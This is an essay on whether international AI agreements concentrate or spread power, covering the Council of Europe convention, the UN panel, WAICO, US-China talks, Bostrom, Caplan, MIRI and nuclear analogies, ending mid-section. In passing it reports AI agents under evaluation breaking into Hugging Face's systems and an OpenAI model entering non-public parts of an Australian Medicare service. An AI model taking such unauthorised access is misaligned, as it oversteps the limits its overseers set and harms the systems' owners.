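# Whether international AI agreements concentrate or spread political power

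## What the question asks and which AI agreements exist

International AI agreements are arrangements among states about how governments and companies develop, use and share artificial intelligence. Most are recent. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, wrote the first treaty on the subject. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a yearly forum in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and that autumn the United States and China discussed a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Proposals go much further. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists 49, including bodies that would enforce limits on AI development.

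Much of the dispute over these proposals is about power. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Four months later, President Trump rejected global AI regulation altogether, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Whether binding international rules for AI would concentrate political power or spread it depends partly on facts and partly on how one defines those terms.

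### Regimes, delegation and pooling

An international regime consists of the rules, decision procedures and organisations through which states govern one subject together. An apartment building has a similar regime on a small scale, made up of the house rules, the owners' meeting and the firm that manages the stairwell. A rule is binding when it creates a legal obligation, such as each owner's duty to pay the service charge, while a notice asking people to close the front door quietly is only a recommendation. A rule can be binding even if some people disobey it. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, give the example of speed limits, which are still law even though drivers break them.

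States delegate when they hand tasks or decisions to an international body's own staff, experts or judges. They pool when they decide jointly under a rule that lets a majority override a member. In the same way, the owners of a shared building delegate when they hire a manager and let the manager choose the plumber, and they pool when they vote on a new roof and the owners who voted no must pay anyway.

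A body with delegated powers may pursue its own agenda, whereas under pooling a state may be outvoted by a majority of other states. Hooghe and Marks cite the political scientist David Lake, who observed that much of the worry about international organisations is about pooling, though popular debate often fails to distinguish it from delegation. An unaccountable AI agency and a hostile bloc of governments therefore call for different safeguards.

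### Four directions in which power can move

An agreement can shift power to an international body, to the strongest states, to national executives, or to companies. A national executive is the part of a state that negotiates and carries out treaties, as distinct from its parliament and courts. The same agreement can concentrate power in one of these ways while spreading it in another.

The European Union's entry into the Council of Europe's AI convention shifts power from national governments to the Union. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), a draft from July of that year, only the Union becomes a party, so member states such as France and Poland get no seats of their own. Power also shifts toward executives, because the European Commission represents the Union in the convention's meetings, on positions that national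 governments help to settle. The European Parliament backed the convention by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the Union's consent procedure lets it only accept or refuse a treaty. However, the convention also limits what these executives can do with AI at home, because it obliges parties to give people a way to complain and enough information to contest decisions that rest substantially on AI.

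In this case, power moved up a good deal compared with a Europe that had no common AI law, but rather little compared with the Europe of 2025. The Union had already passed its AI Act by then, and the draft decision bases the Union's exclusive right to join on that law. The answer therefore depends on the baseline, which is how power would be distributed without the agreement. A treaty that gave Washington and Beijing each a veto over the largest AI training projects would concentrate power compared with an assembly of equal states, but divide it compared with a future in which one government or one company leads alone. Two people can agree on every clause of such a treaty and still disagree about its effect, because they expect different things to happen without it.

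Formal power consists of votes and legal competence. Informal power comes from money, staff, expertise and the right to host, and is often distributed differently. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai whatever its voting rules. The UN's AI panel depends partly on voluntary contributions, which both states and companies may make but which must be public. In 2026 the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The agreement gives Microsoft a working relationship with the organisation whose secretariat will serve the parties to the AI convention, though no vote in the convention itself. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much influence this gives the company.

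### How political scientists measure international authority

Formal power is easier to measure, and Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their co-authors have gone furthest in doing so. They use an organisation's written rules to record who may do what at each stage of deciding, in each area of decision, such as the budget or the suspension of members. Delegation rises when an independent body such as a secretariat has a real part in the process, for instance by drafting proposals. Pooling depends on whether states decide by majority or need unanimity, whether each state must ratify the result before it applies, and how far the result binds. The 2014 study combines up to 70 such items into two scores for each of 72 organisations. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to 76 organisations and scores them year by year from 1950 to 2010.

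The delegation and pooling scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02 across the 72 organisations. The International Maritime Organization, which governs shipping, ranks in the top tenth for pooling. Its assembly decides by simple majority, with one vote for each state, but its 300 staff mostly do secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. South Asia's regional association scores zero on both measures. The European Union scores highest on delegation, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank score highest on pooling.

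Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with many members tend to delegate and pool more authority. Those with a broad range of tasks delegate more but pool less, presumably because governments want to keep their vetoes when a decision could affect any part of domestic politics. If AI bodies follow this pattern, a worldwide agency with one narrow technical task would be the most likely to use majority voting, and a body with a broad remit over AI would more probably combine an active secretariat with national vetoes. This is a correlation among organisations as they stood in 2010, before any AI body existed, so it supports only an expectation about AI bodies.

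The scores cover only the authority set out in formal rules, and organisations with identical rules can have very different power relations among their members. NATO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have the same scores on the 2014 chart, 0.28 for delegation and zero for pooling, although the United States has an influence in NATO that no member has in the Asian body. A high pooling score shows that members can lose votes, but not which members usually lose them. Because the method scores organisations, it cannot detect a shift of power from parliament to government within a state, or from states to companies. Of the four directions, it measures the first well, the second partly and the other two not at all.

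### The agreements in place at the end of 2026

Four arrangements deserve the name of an international AI agreement with some claim to wide reach, and they differ sharply in legal force.

| Agreement | Status | Does it bind, and whom? | Can a member lose a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified; not in force (October 2026) | Yes, once in force: the states that ratify, and the EU | Not on amendments, which every party must accept; other voting rules do not exist yet |
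| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both began work in 2026 | No | Yes, when the General Assembly votes, as on the panel's members |
| WAICO | 29 states signed in July 2026; China has ratified; three ratifications bring it into force | The founding agreement will bind its members; it has issued no AI rules | Yes, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails |
| US-China dialogue | Talks, and a summit understanding in November 2026 | No published binding text | No; both sides must agree |

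The Council of Europe convention is the only one of the four agreements that sets binding rules about AI itself. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification, although the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada are among the signatories. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its 27 member states are leaving ratification to it. The three required ratifications must therefore come from Council members outside the Union, such as Norway, Switzerland,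 Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

Even in force, the convention would have little effect on the contest over frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time. It does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, which includes much of a leading laboratory's work before a release. Each party chooses how to address private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, and Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures".

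The convention also gives very little power to any body above the state. Its Conference of the Parties can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes, but no court enforces the convention, and each party designates its own body to oversee compliance. Any party can leave on about three months' notice. Any party can also veto the entry of a state that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations, so a single government could keep China out.

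The voting rules in the Conference are not yet settled, and a large bloc may gain from them. The parties must agree on rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force, and the Council of the EU wants 27 votes for the Union. If all 20 signatory states ratified and held one vote each, the Union would have 27 of 47 votes, or 57 per cent, enough to carry any decision alone under a simple majority rule. The other parties have reason to object, and any of them can block the proposal because the rules require consensus. As a fallback, the draft decision would have the member states join alongside the Union.

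The United Nations arrangements have less legal force and wider membership. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), sets up an expert panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two from any one country or employer. They write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs where they see a need. The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion.

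The panel's reports are not binding, but the vote to appoint its members is the clearest case so far of a leading AI power losing a vote on an AI institution. When the Assembly appointed the 40 experts, the United Nations recorded 117 states in favour and two against, Paraguay and the United States. The stakes were modest because the vote decided only who would assess evidence.

Governments had argued over the panel's independence beforehand. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the panel, and the richer states opposed any such channel. Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American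 technology firms. Four seats don't give these companies control, but the panel has to rely on expertise that industry largely funds.

Such a panel can change the terms of debate. In September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it could not order OpenAI to change anything.

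WAICO is a full organisation with a council and a secretariat. The council can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras. China ratified the agreement in November 2026, and its Foreign Ministry now counts 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The US-China dialogue is looser. The two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but two days earlier it was still unclear who would staff the planned warning channel (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

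None of the four can inspect a laboratory or stop a training project, and the fiercest arguments are about bodies that could. People debating such bodies therefore rely heavily on older institutions and draft treaties, and they take four positions. Some think a global authority strong enough to control AI would be too strong for anyone to check. Others expect agreements to favour the states already in the lead, the national executives that negotiate them and the large companies whose knowledge they need. Advocates of mutual limits believe binding restraints on everyone are the best way to stop one government or company from dominating the rest. Defenders of polycentric governance would divide authority among many formally independent bodies that follow some shared rules, so that no single body controls AI.

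## The view that a global AI authority would have too much power

People who fear a global AI authority usually have in mind a body strong enough to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a forbidden AI system. They argue that a ban or cap has to cover every country, because developers could move to a country that stayed outside it, or that country's government could go ahead alone. Enforcing the limit would then require an authority that could detect and stop violations everywhere, even inside the most powerful states. That authority would have no outside rival, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. If the wrong people took control of it, or its leaders slowly changed their aims, nobody outside it could correct the problem.

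The argument is about what would happen if states took binding limits on AI seriously. It is sound only if every step is true, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

### Bostrom's case for global enforcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for worldwide enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because making one takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, cities could not have survived without drastic policing.

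Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, there is no reliable way to solve the gravest conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

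If Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the world needs much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. Bostrom gives the example of a biological weapon that one person could make and that could kill billions. A single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it did so because its constitution protects privacy. To illustrate such policing, he imagines a world where everybody wears cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor in real time.

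Bostrom also warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure", because a world government committed to a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Even a surveillance system that governments built and held in reserve would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He gives no overall verdict, and suggests starting with partial measures in the riskiest fields, such as closer oversight of biotechnology. He adds that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times, with several independent parties able to veto its use, might carry less risk of tyranny than one built in a rush during a crisis.

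How much of this applies to AI depends on who could build a dangerous system. When individuals can cause the devastation, Bostrom thinks only close surveillance of everyone would help. When powerful states have reasons to act destructively, he doubts that watching citizens would help much, because the states mainly need to restrain one another. He names AI as a possible source of this kind of conflict between states. As long as frontier AI requires enormous data centres, a treaty could work by monitoring a limited number of large sites. If anyone could train a dangerous system at home, prevention would again require close surveillance of everyone.

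### Why a world state might last

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what ended the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century. Nazi Germany faced no serious opposition at home and fell only to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China changed course after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors would not go on sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thought economic failure did not explain the change, since both regimes were very secure while millions starved.

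The successors moderated largely because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. A regime can shield its officials from the comparison by closing its borders, as North Korea has, but then it stops borrowing foreign ideas and eventually falls dangerously far behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better country to envy and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

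Caplan sees the risk of lasting totalitarianism as depending heavily on how many independent countries remain. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years, and then lasts a thousand more, at 5 per cent overall, 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses, and history offers very few independent cases to base them on. They imply that he gives a single world state a chance of at most about 20 per cent, since 20 per cent multiplied by 25 per cent already gives the full 5 per cent. By the same estimates, an AI treaty that made a world state one percentage point more likely would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny, while a treaty that did not reduce the number or independence of countries would add almost nothing.

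Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's system of separate states does. Caplan agreed that a world government would begin democratically if it came at all. But he worried that its democracy would later decay, with no free country left outside as a "safety valve".

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by leaving. He also thinks that voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would get worse under a world government. Somin supports globalisation, so his objection does not come from nationalism.

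Immanuel Kant objected to a universal state two centuries before Caplan but, unlike Caplan, expected such a state to collapse. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred a federation of free states to one monarchy over all of them because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He believed a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. His reasoning depended heavily on distance, however, which matters far less to a government with instant communications and automated surveillance.

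### Fear as the road to world government

The investor Peter Thiel believes that fear of technology could produce a world state. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that people who talk constantly about existential risk tend to offer world government as the remedy. Thiel puts this in religious terms, saying that the Antichrist would take power by promising to save people from Armageddon. In secular terms, his claim is that frightened people may accept an authority they would otherwise refuse, and may not ask how they could later get rid of it.

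Caplan described the route in more detail with an environmental example. In his scenario, governments find that treaties on single problems achieve too little, so they adopt one broad treaty and put economic pressure on countries that refuse to join. Environmental rules affect the whole economy, so a world agency strong enough to enforce them would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. He thought this would make world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable.

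An AI agency could also become too powerful if its remit covered every use of AI, since AI now touches most kinds of work. An agency that only enforced a cap on the largest training projects would have much less room to grow. It could still grow through mandate expansion, which means taking on tasks or powers that its members did not originally agree to. How often that happens has to be judged from the historical record.

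Caplan concedes that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, but he thinks people have usually overrated such dangers. Much of his disagreement with supporters of an AI ban is therefore about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some of it is about values, because Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

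### American objections to global control

The US government also opposes a global AI authority, but its objections are mostly about losing national control and slowing an industry. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In its statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that session, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN counterproductive and insisted that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. These objections would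 apply even to a perfectly democratic world agency.

Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, so the United States would restrict itself while China caught up or moved ahead. Checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which they think rival governments are very unlikely to grant. They also worry that a treaty limiting what AI systems can do might limit what people can say and learn with them, and that foreign governments could press Americans to give up First Amendment protections.

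McBride and Thierer expect treaties to be too weak to hold China, whereas Caplan and Thiel fear an authority too strong for anyone to resist. No single treaty can have both faults, but together the objections pose a dilemma. If China can ignore a treaty, the United States loses its lead without any gain in safety, but an enforcer strong enough to coerce China could coerce anyone. This dilemma assumes that only a superior power can make a state comply. The United States and China might also comply because each is watching the other and would resume building if the other cheated. McBride and Thierer see American leadership as protecting the free world, while someone who distrusts any dominant power would see it as part of the problem.

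The US government has not softened its rejection of global control of AI since 2025. Kratsios repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios warned the Security Council that same week against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reported.

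The United States has been more willing to talk. It took part at working level in that summer's UN dialogue (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Days after Trump's speech, it agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and presented a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The Shenzhen understanding with Xi Jinping followed in November. American policy towards China has shifted repeatedly, but none of these steps created an authority above the two governments.

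### The danger of a single AGI project

Some proposals would have states build advanced AI together instead of limiting it. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human economic work. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner the power to rule the world and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good. He argues that a project able to overpower everyone else wrongs them even if it treats them well, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave.

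Cotton-Barratt thinks power corrupts people mainly by freeing them from social pressure. Most people and organisations behave decently in part because others can reward or punish them. Someone with enough power no longer needs anyone's approval, hears less criticism, and attracts colleagues who want power for themselves. He thinks a large coalition of countries would be better than one company or one state, but he would still doubt its legitimacy unless citizens consented to it and, ideally, oversaw it. If AI advances very quickly, there may be no time to get that consent.

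He prefers several projects that compete to sell their services and can punish one another for misconduct, although they might collude. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and he concedes that spreading development across projects could make high safety standards harder to maintain.

The argument applies far more to joint development of AGI than to joint limits on it, because nobody would have AGI under a ban that binds everyone. A milder version still applies to some limits. Cotton-Barratt distrusts any single point of control, and an agency that alone decided who may train powerful systems would be one. Its officials would have no AGI of their own, but they could decide which companies and countries were allowed to get ahead.

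### MIRI's reply and its limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the online companion to their book on the subject, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that prohibiting one more research programme would be "a drop in the bucket". It adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that the ban would also bind governments, so no state could take over the work it had forbidden companies to do. It also says enforcement need not intrude on ordinary life, because building a cutting-edge AI takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

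The promise to bind governments does the most to address the fear of tyranny. If the enforcer could keep building superintelligence while everyone else had to stop, the ban would give it the advantage that Cotton-Barratt worries about. If the enforcer must stop too, it gains the power to inspect and stop projects, but no superintelligence it could use to conquer the world.

The nuclear precedent offers limited reassurance that a global AI authority would not become too powerful. Nine states have nuclear weapons, as Bostrom notes, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Arms control could stay mild partly because the world tolerated these failures. MIRI's researchers believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they cannot accept nine exceptions. The history of a regime that tolerated exceptions therefore reveals little about the politics of one that allows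 none. However, compliance might be easier to secure for AI, because a government that shared MIRI's view would expect its own superintelligence to kill its citizens too. Nuclear powers never had that reason to comply.

The claim that enforcement would be unobtrusive holds only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. The MIRI reply concedes that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving, and concludes that governments should not let them improve that far. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, therefore restricts dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, while keeping current, safe AI applications available. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to police an idea in a researcher's notebook. Rules on research could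 also limit what scientists study and publish, which makes McBride and Thierer's worry about speech a serious one.

### A limit on one activity and a body with its own power

The conclusion of the tyranny argument depends heavily on what the authority owns, but the argument groups together all authorities that can enforce a limit. The table's middle column covers a limit that member states enforce with their own police, courts and sanctions. The last column covers a body with armed forces, or AI systems, that no member can match.

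| Claim in the argument | Limit on one activity, enforced by states | Body with its own forces or superior AI |
|---|---|---|
| The limit must cover every country | Mostly true: it must cover every country able to build the forbidden systems | True, and the body could impose it on countries that never joined |
| Someone must be able to coerce everywhere | Partly true: states police their own territory and press one another to comply | True, and the body can do so itself |
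| There is no rival and no exit | True only of AI policy | True |
| Nothing corrects a failure | False while members can withhold money and staff, or leave | Largely true |

A body that needs its members' money, staff and police has to keep enough of them content. Caplan's mechanism also would not start under a limit on one activity, because countries would still differ in wealth and freedom, and officials and citizens could still compare them. They would lose one useful comparison, since no country would be free to try the alternative and show the others what they were missing if the limit were a mistake. Such a mistake could do great harm, but it would be a bad policy that states can repeal.

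Enforcing an AI agreement could turn a limit on everyone into a monopoly for one organisation. In one of his nuclear examples, Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep its own arsenal as insurance against a state that secretly rearmed. The AI equivalent would be an agency that kept the only advanced systems, perhaps to help it catch cheats. Its founders might see this monopoly as a technical safeguard.

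The right to leave is harder to settle, because it protects members against an agency that goes wrong but also lets a state withdraw and build the AI that the agreement bans. Supporters of a strict ban will want to make leaving difficult, through sanctions or force, but the harder it is to leave, the more the tyranny argument applies. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement centred on a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two could restrain each other, but a small country would have little protection if both decided to coerce it.

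## The view that agreements strengthen leading states, national executives and large companies

Some critics of international AI agreements fear that an agreement could strengthen whoever writes its rules, even if it creates no new authority. They start from cases such as a small country under pressure from both Washington and Beijing, where two strong states can already make rules for it without a world government.

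### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, and no other country can qualify. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology such as power reactors, and every member, including the five, agrees to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

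The Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited both the five recognised nuclear powers and the countries without nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have these weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The five kept their arsenals and faced fewer new rivals, while the other countries could give up the option of building a bomb knowing that most of their neighbours had done the same.

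Critics complain that the five never kept their side of the bargain on disarmament. The disarmament clause has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has set a date for giving up its last ones. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced agreements on nuclear risks when they met in China in November 2026. States without nuclear weapons again had to wait for the nuclear powers to settle the matter among themselves.

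Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons have little leverage left over the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, each of which can veto any amendment. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so states without nuclear weapons could threaten to let it lapse, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement with an expiry date would let weaker members renegotiate it if the stronger ones had not kept their promises.

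The five nuclear-weapon states would have had their bombs without the NPT, so its main effect was to make an existing gap permanent in law while protecting everyone from a wider spread. The treaty's timing explains much of this. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from catching up. The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal from 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed because the Soviet Union thought it would cement American dominance. If AI follows this pattern, the two leading states will sign an agreement once neither can beat the other, and the countries behind them will give up the most.

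### Chips as the price of joining

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the design of the nuclear non-proliferation regime to compute. Each government would first regulate its own frontier developers. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

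Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A state that failed certification would have almost nowhere else to buy chips.

Belfield thinks states would gain by joining. They would get the chips needed to train frontier models and run them for many users. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, and members would have some assurance that nobody was training a dangerous system in secret. The burden would be light, since the rules would focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies. Most countries have no frontier developer, so certification would presumably require little of them.

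These gains depend on what would happen to a state that stayed out. A country that would otherwise get no chips is better off joining, but it may still be worse off than in an open market, where it could have bought them without anyone's approval.

The agency would issue the certificate, but the governments that host the chip industry would still control exports. Whether the agreement spreads power therefore depends on whether a certified state has a right to buy or an exporting government can still refuse it. Exporters can also choose to supply a state that doesn't meet the usual conditions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed under American pressure to allow civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Countries that had given up the bomb in exchange for that trade had reason to question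 what they had gained by doing so.

However, the United States already controls much of the chip trade alone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, as the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. That same week the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. An agreement that gave every state the right to buy chips after passing the same published test would reduce Washington's power. But if the agreement only added an international certificate to sales that Washington still approved at its discretion, it would leave that discretion intact and give it more legitimacy.

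Excluding countries also gradually weakens control over access to chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, there will be two groups of suppliers, and countries left out of one can turn to the other. Organisations such as WAICO may also become more attractive to them.

Belfield's fourth proposal goes beyond regulation to have a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies train frontier AI itself. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate than a project run by one state or by a technology giant. That is plausible, but countries outside the partnership would have to deal with members that both led the development of frontier AI and included the governments with the most control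 over the chips.

### The US-China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China show how much two states can decide for others without a treaty. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

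At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments published separate accounts of the outcome. Both accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House promised another exchange "by November", while China promised one "in November". China's Commerce Ministry counted the September trade talks as the first session of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

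The November session appears not to have taken place as a separate meeting. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi urged both countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI.

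None of this obliges either government to limit a training project or share a model, and neither has said publicly which incidents it must report. The dialogue binds no other country.

The two governments could still influence other countries through the definitions they choose. Before the planned session, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state television-linked commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), listed likely topics, including what counts as a major risk, how quickly a government must report an incident, and what should happen if it fails to. Given the source, the list probably reflects Beijing's hopes more than an agreed agenda. Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Companies in the two countries would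 build their systems to meet a standard that Washington and Beijing had agreed on, and most of the world would then be using those systems, even though other governments would not have to adopt the standard.

A two-country channel can leave out the country affected by an AI incident. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing might carry a warning about such an event to China, but nothing either government has announced would entitle Australia to one.

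So far the two governments have settled little even for themselves, so the critics' fear is mostly about what the dialogue could become. China also says that the United Nations should have the central role in AI governance, and Yuyuan Tantian's list included giving more countries a voice. A working channel could benefit everyone if it stopped one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. A country such as Australia would lose nothing from the channel unless the two powers used it as a reason to keep the subject out of wider forums.

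### How bargaining abroad strengthens governments at home

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik described a similar problem inside states. In *Why the European Community Strengthens the State* (1994), he argued that European integration often strengthened national governments against their own parliaments, courts and interest groups, although many people assumed it weakened governments by moving decisions to Brussels. He reasoned that international bargaining gives governments more control over four political resources.

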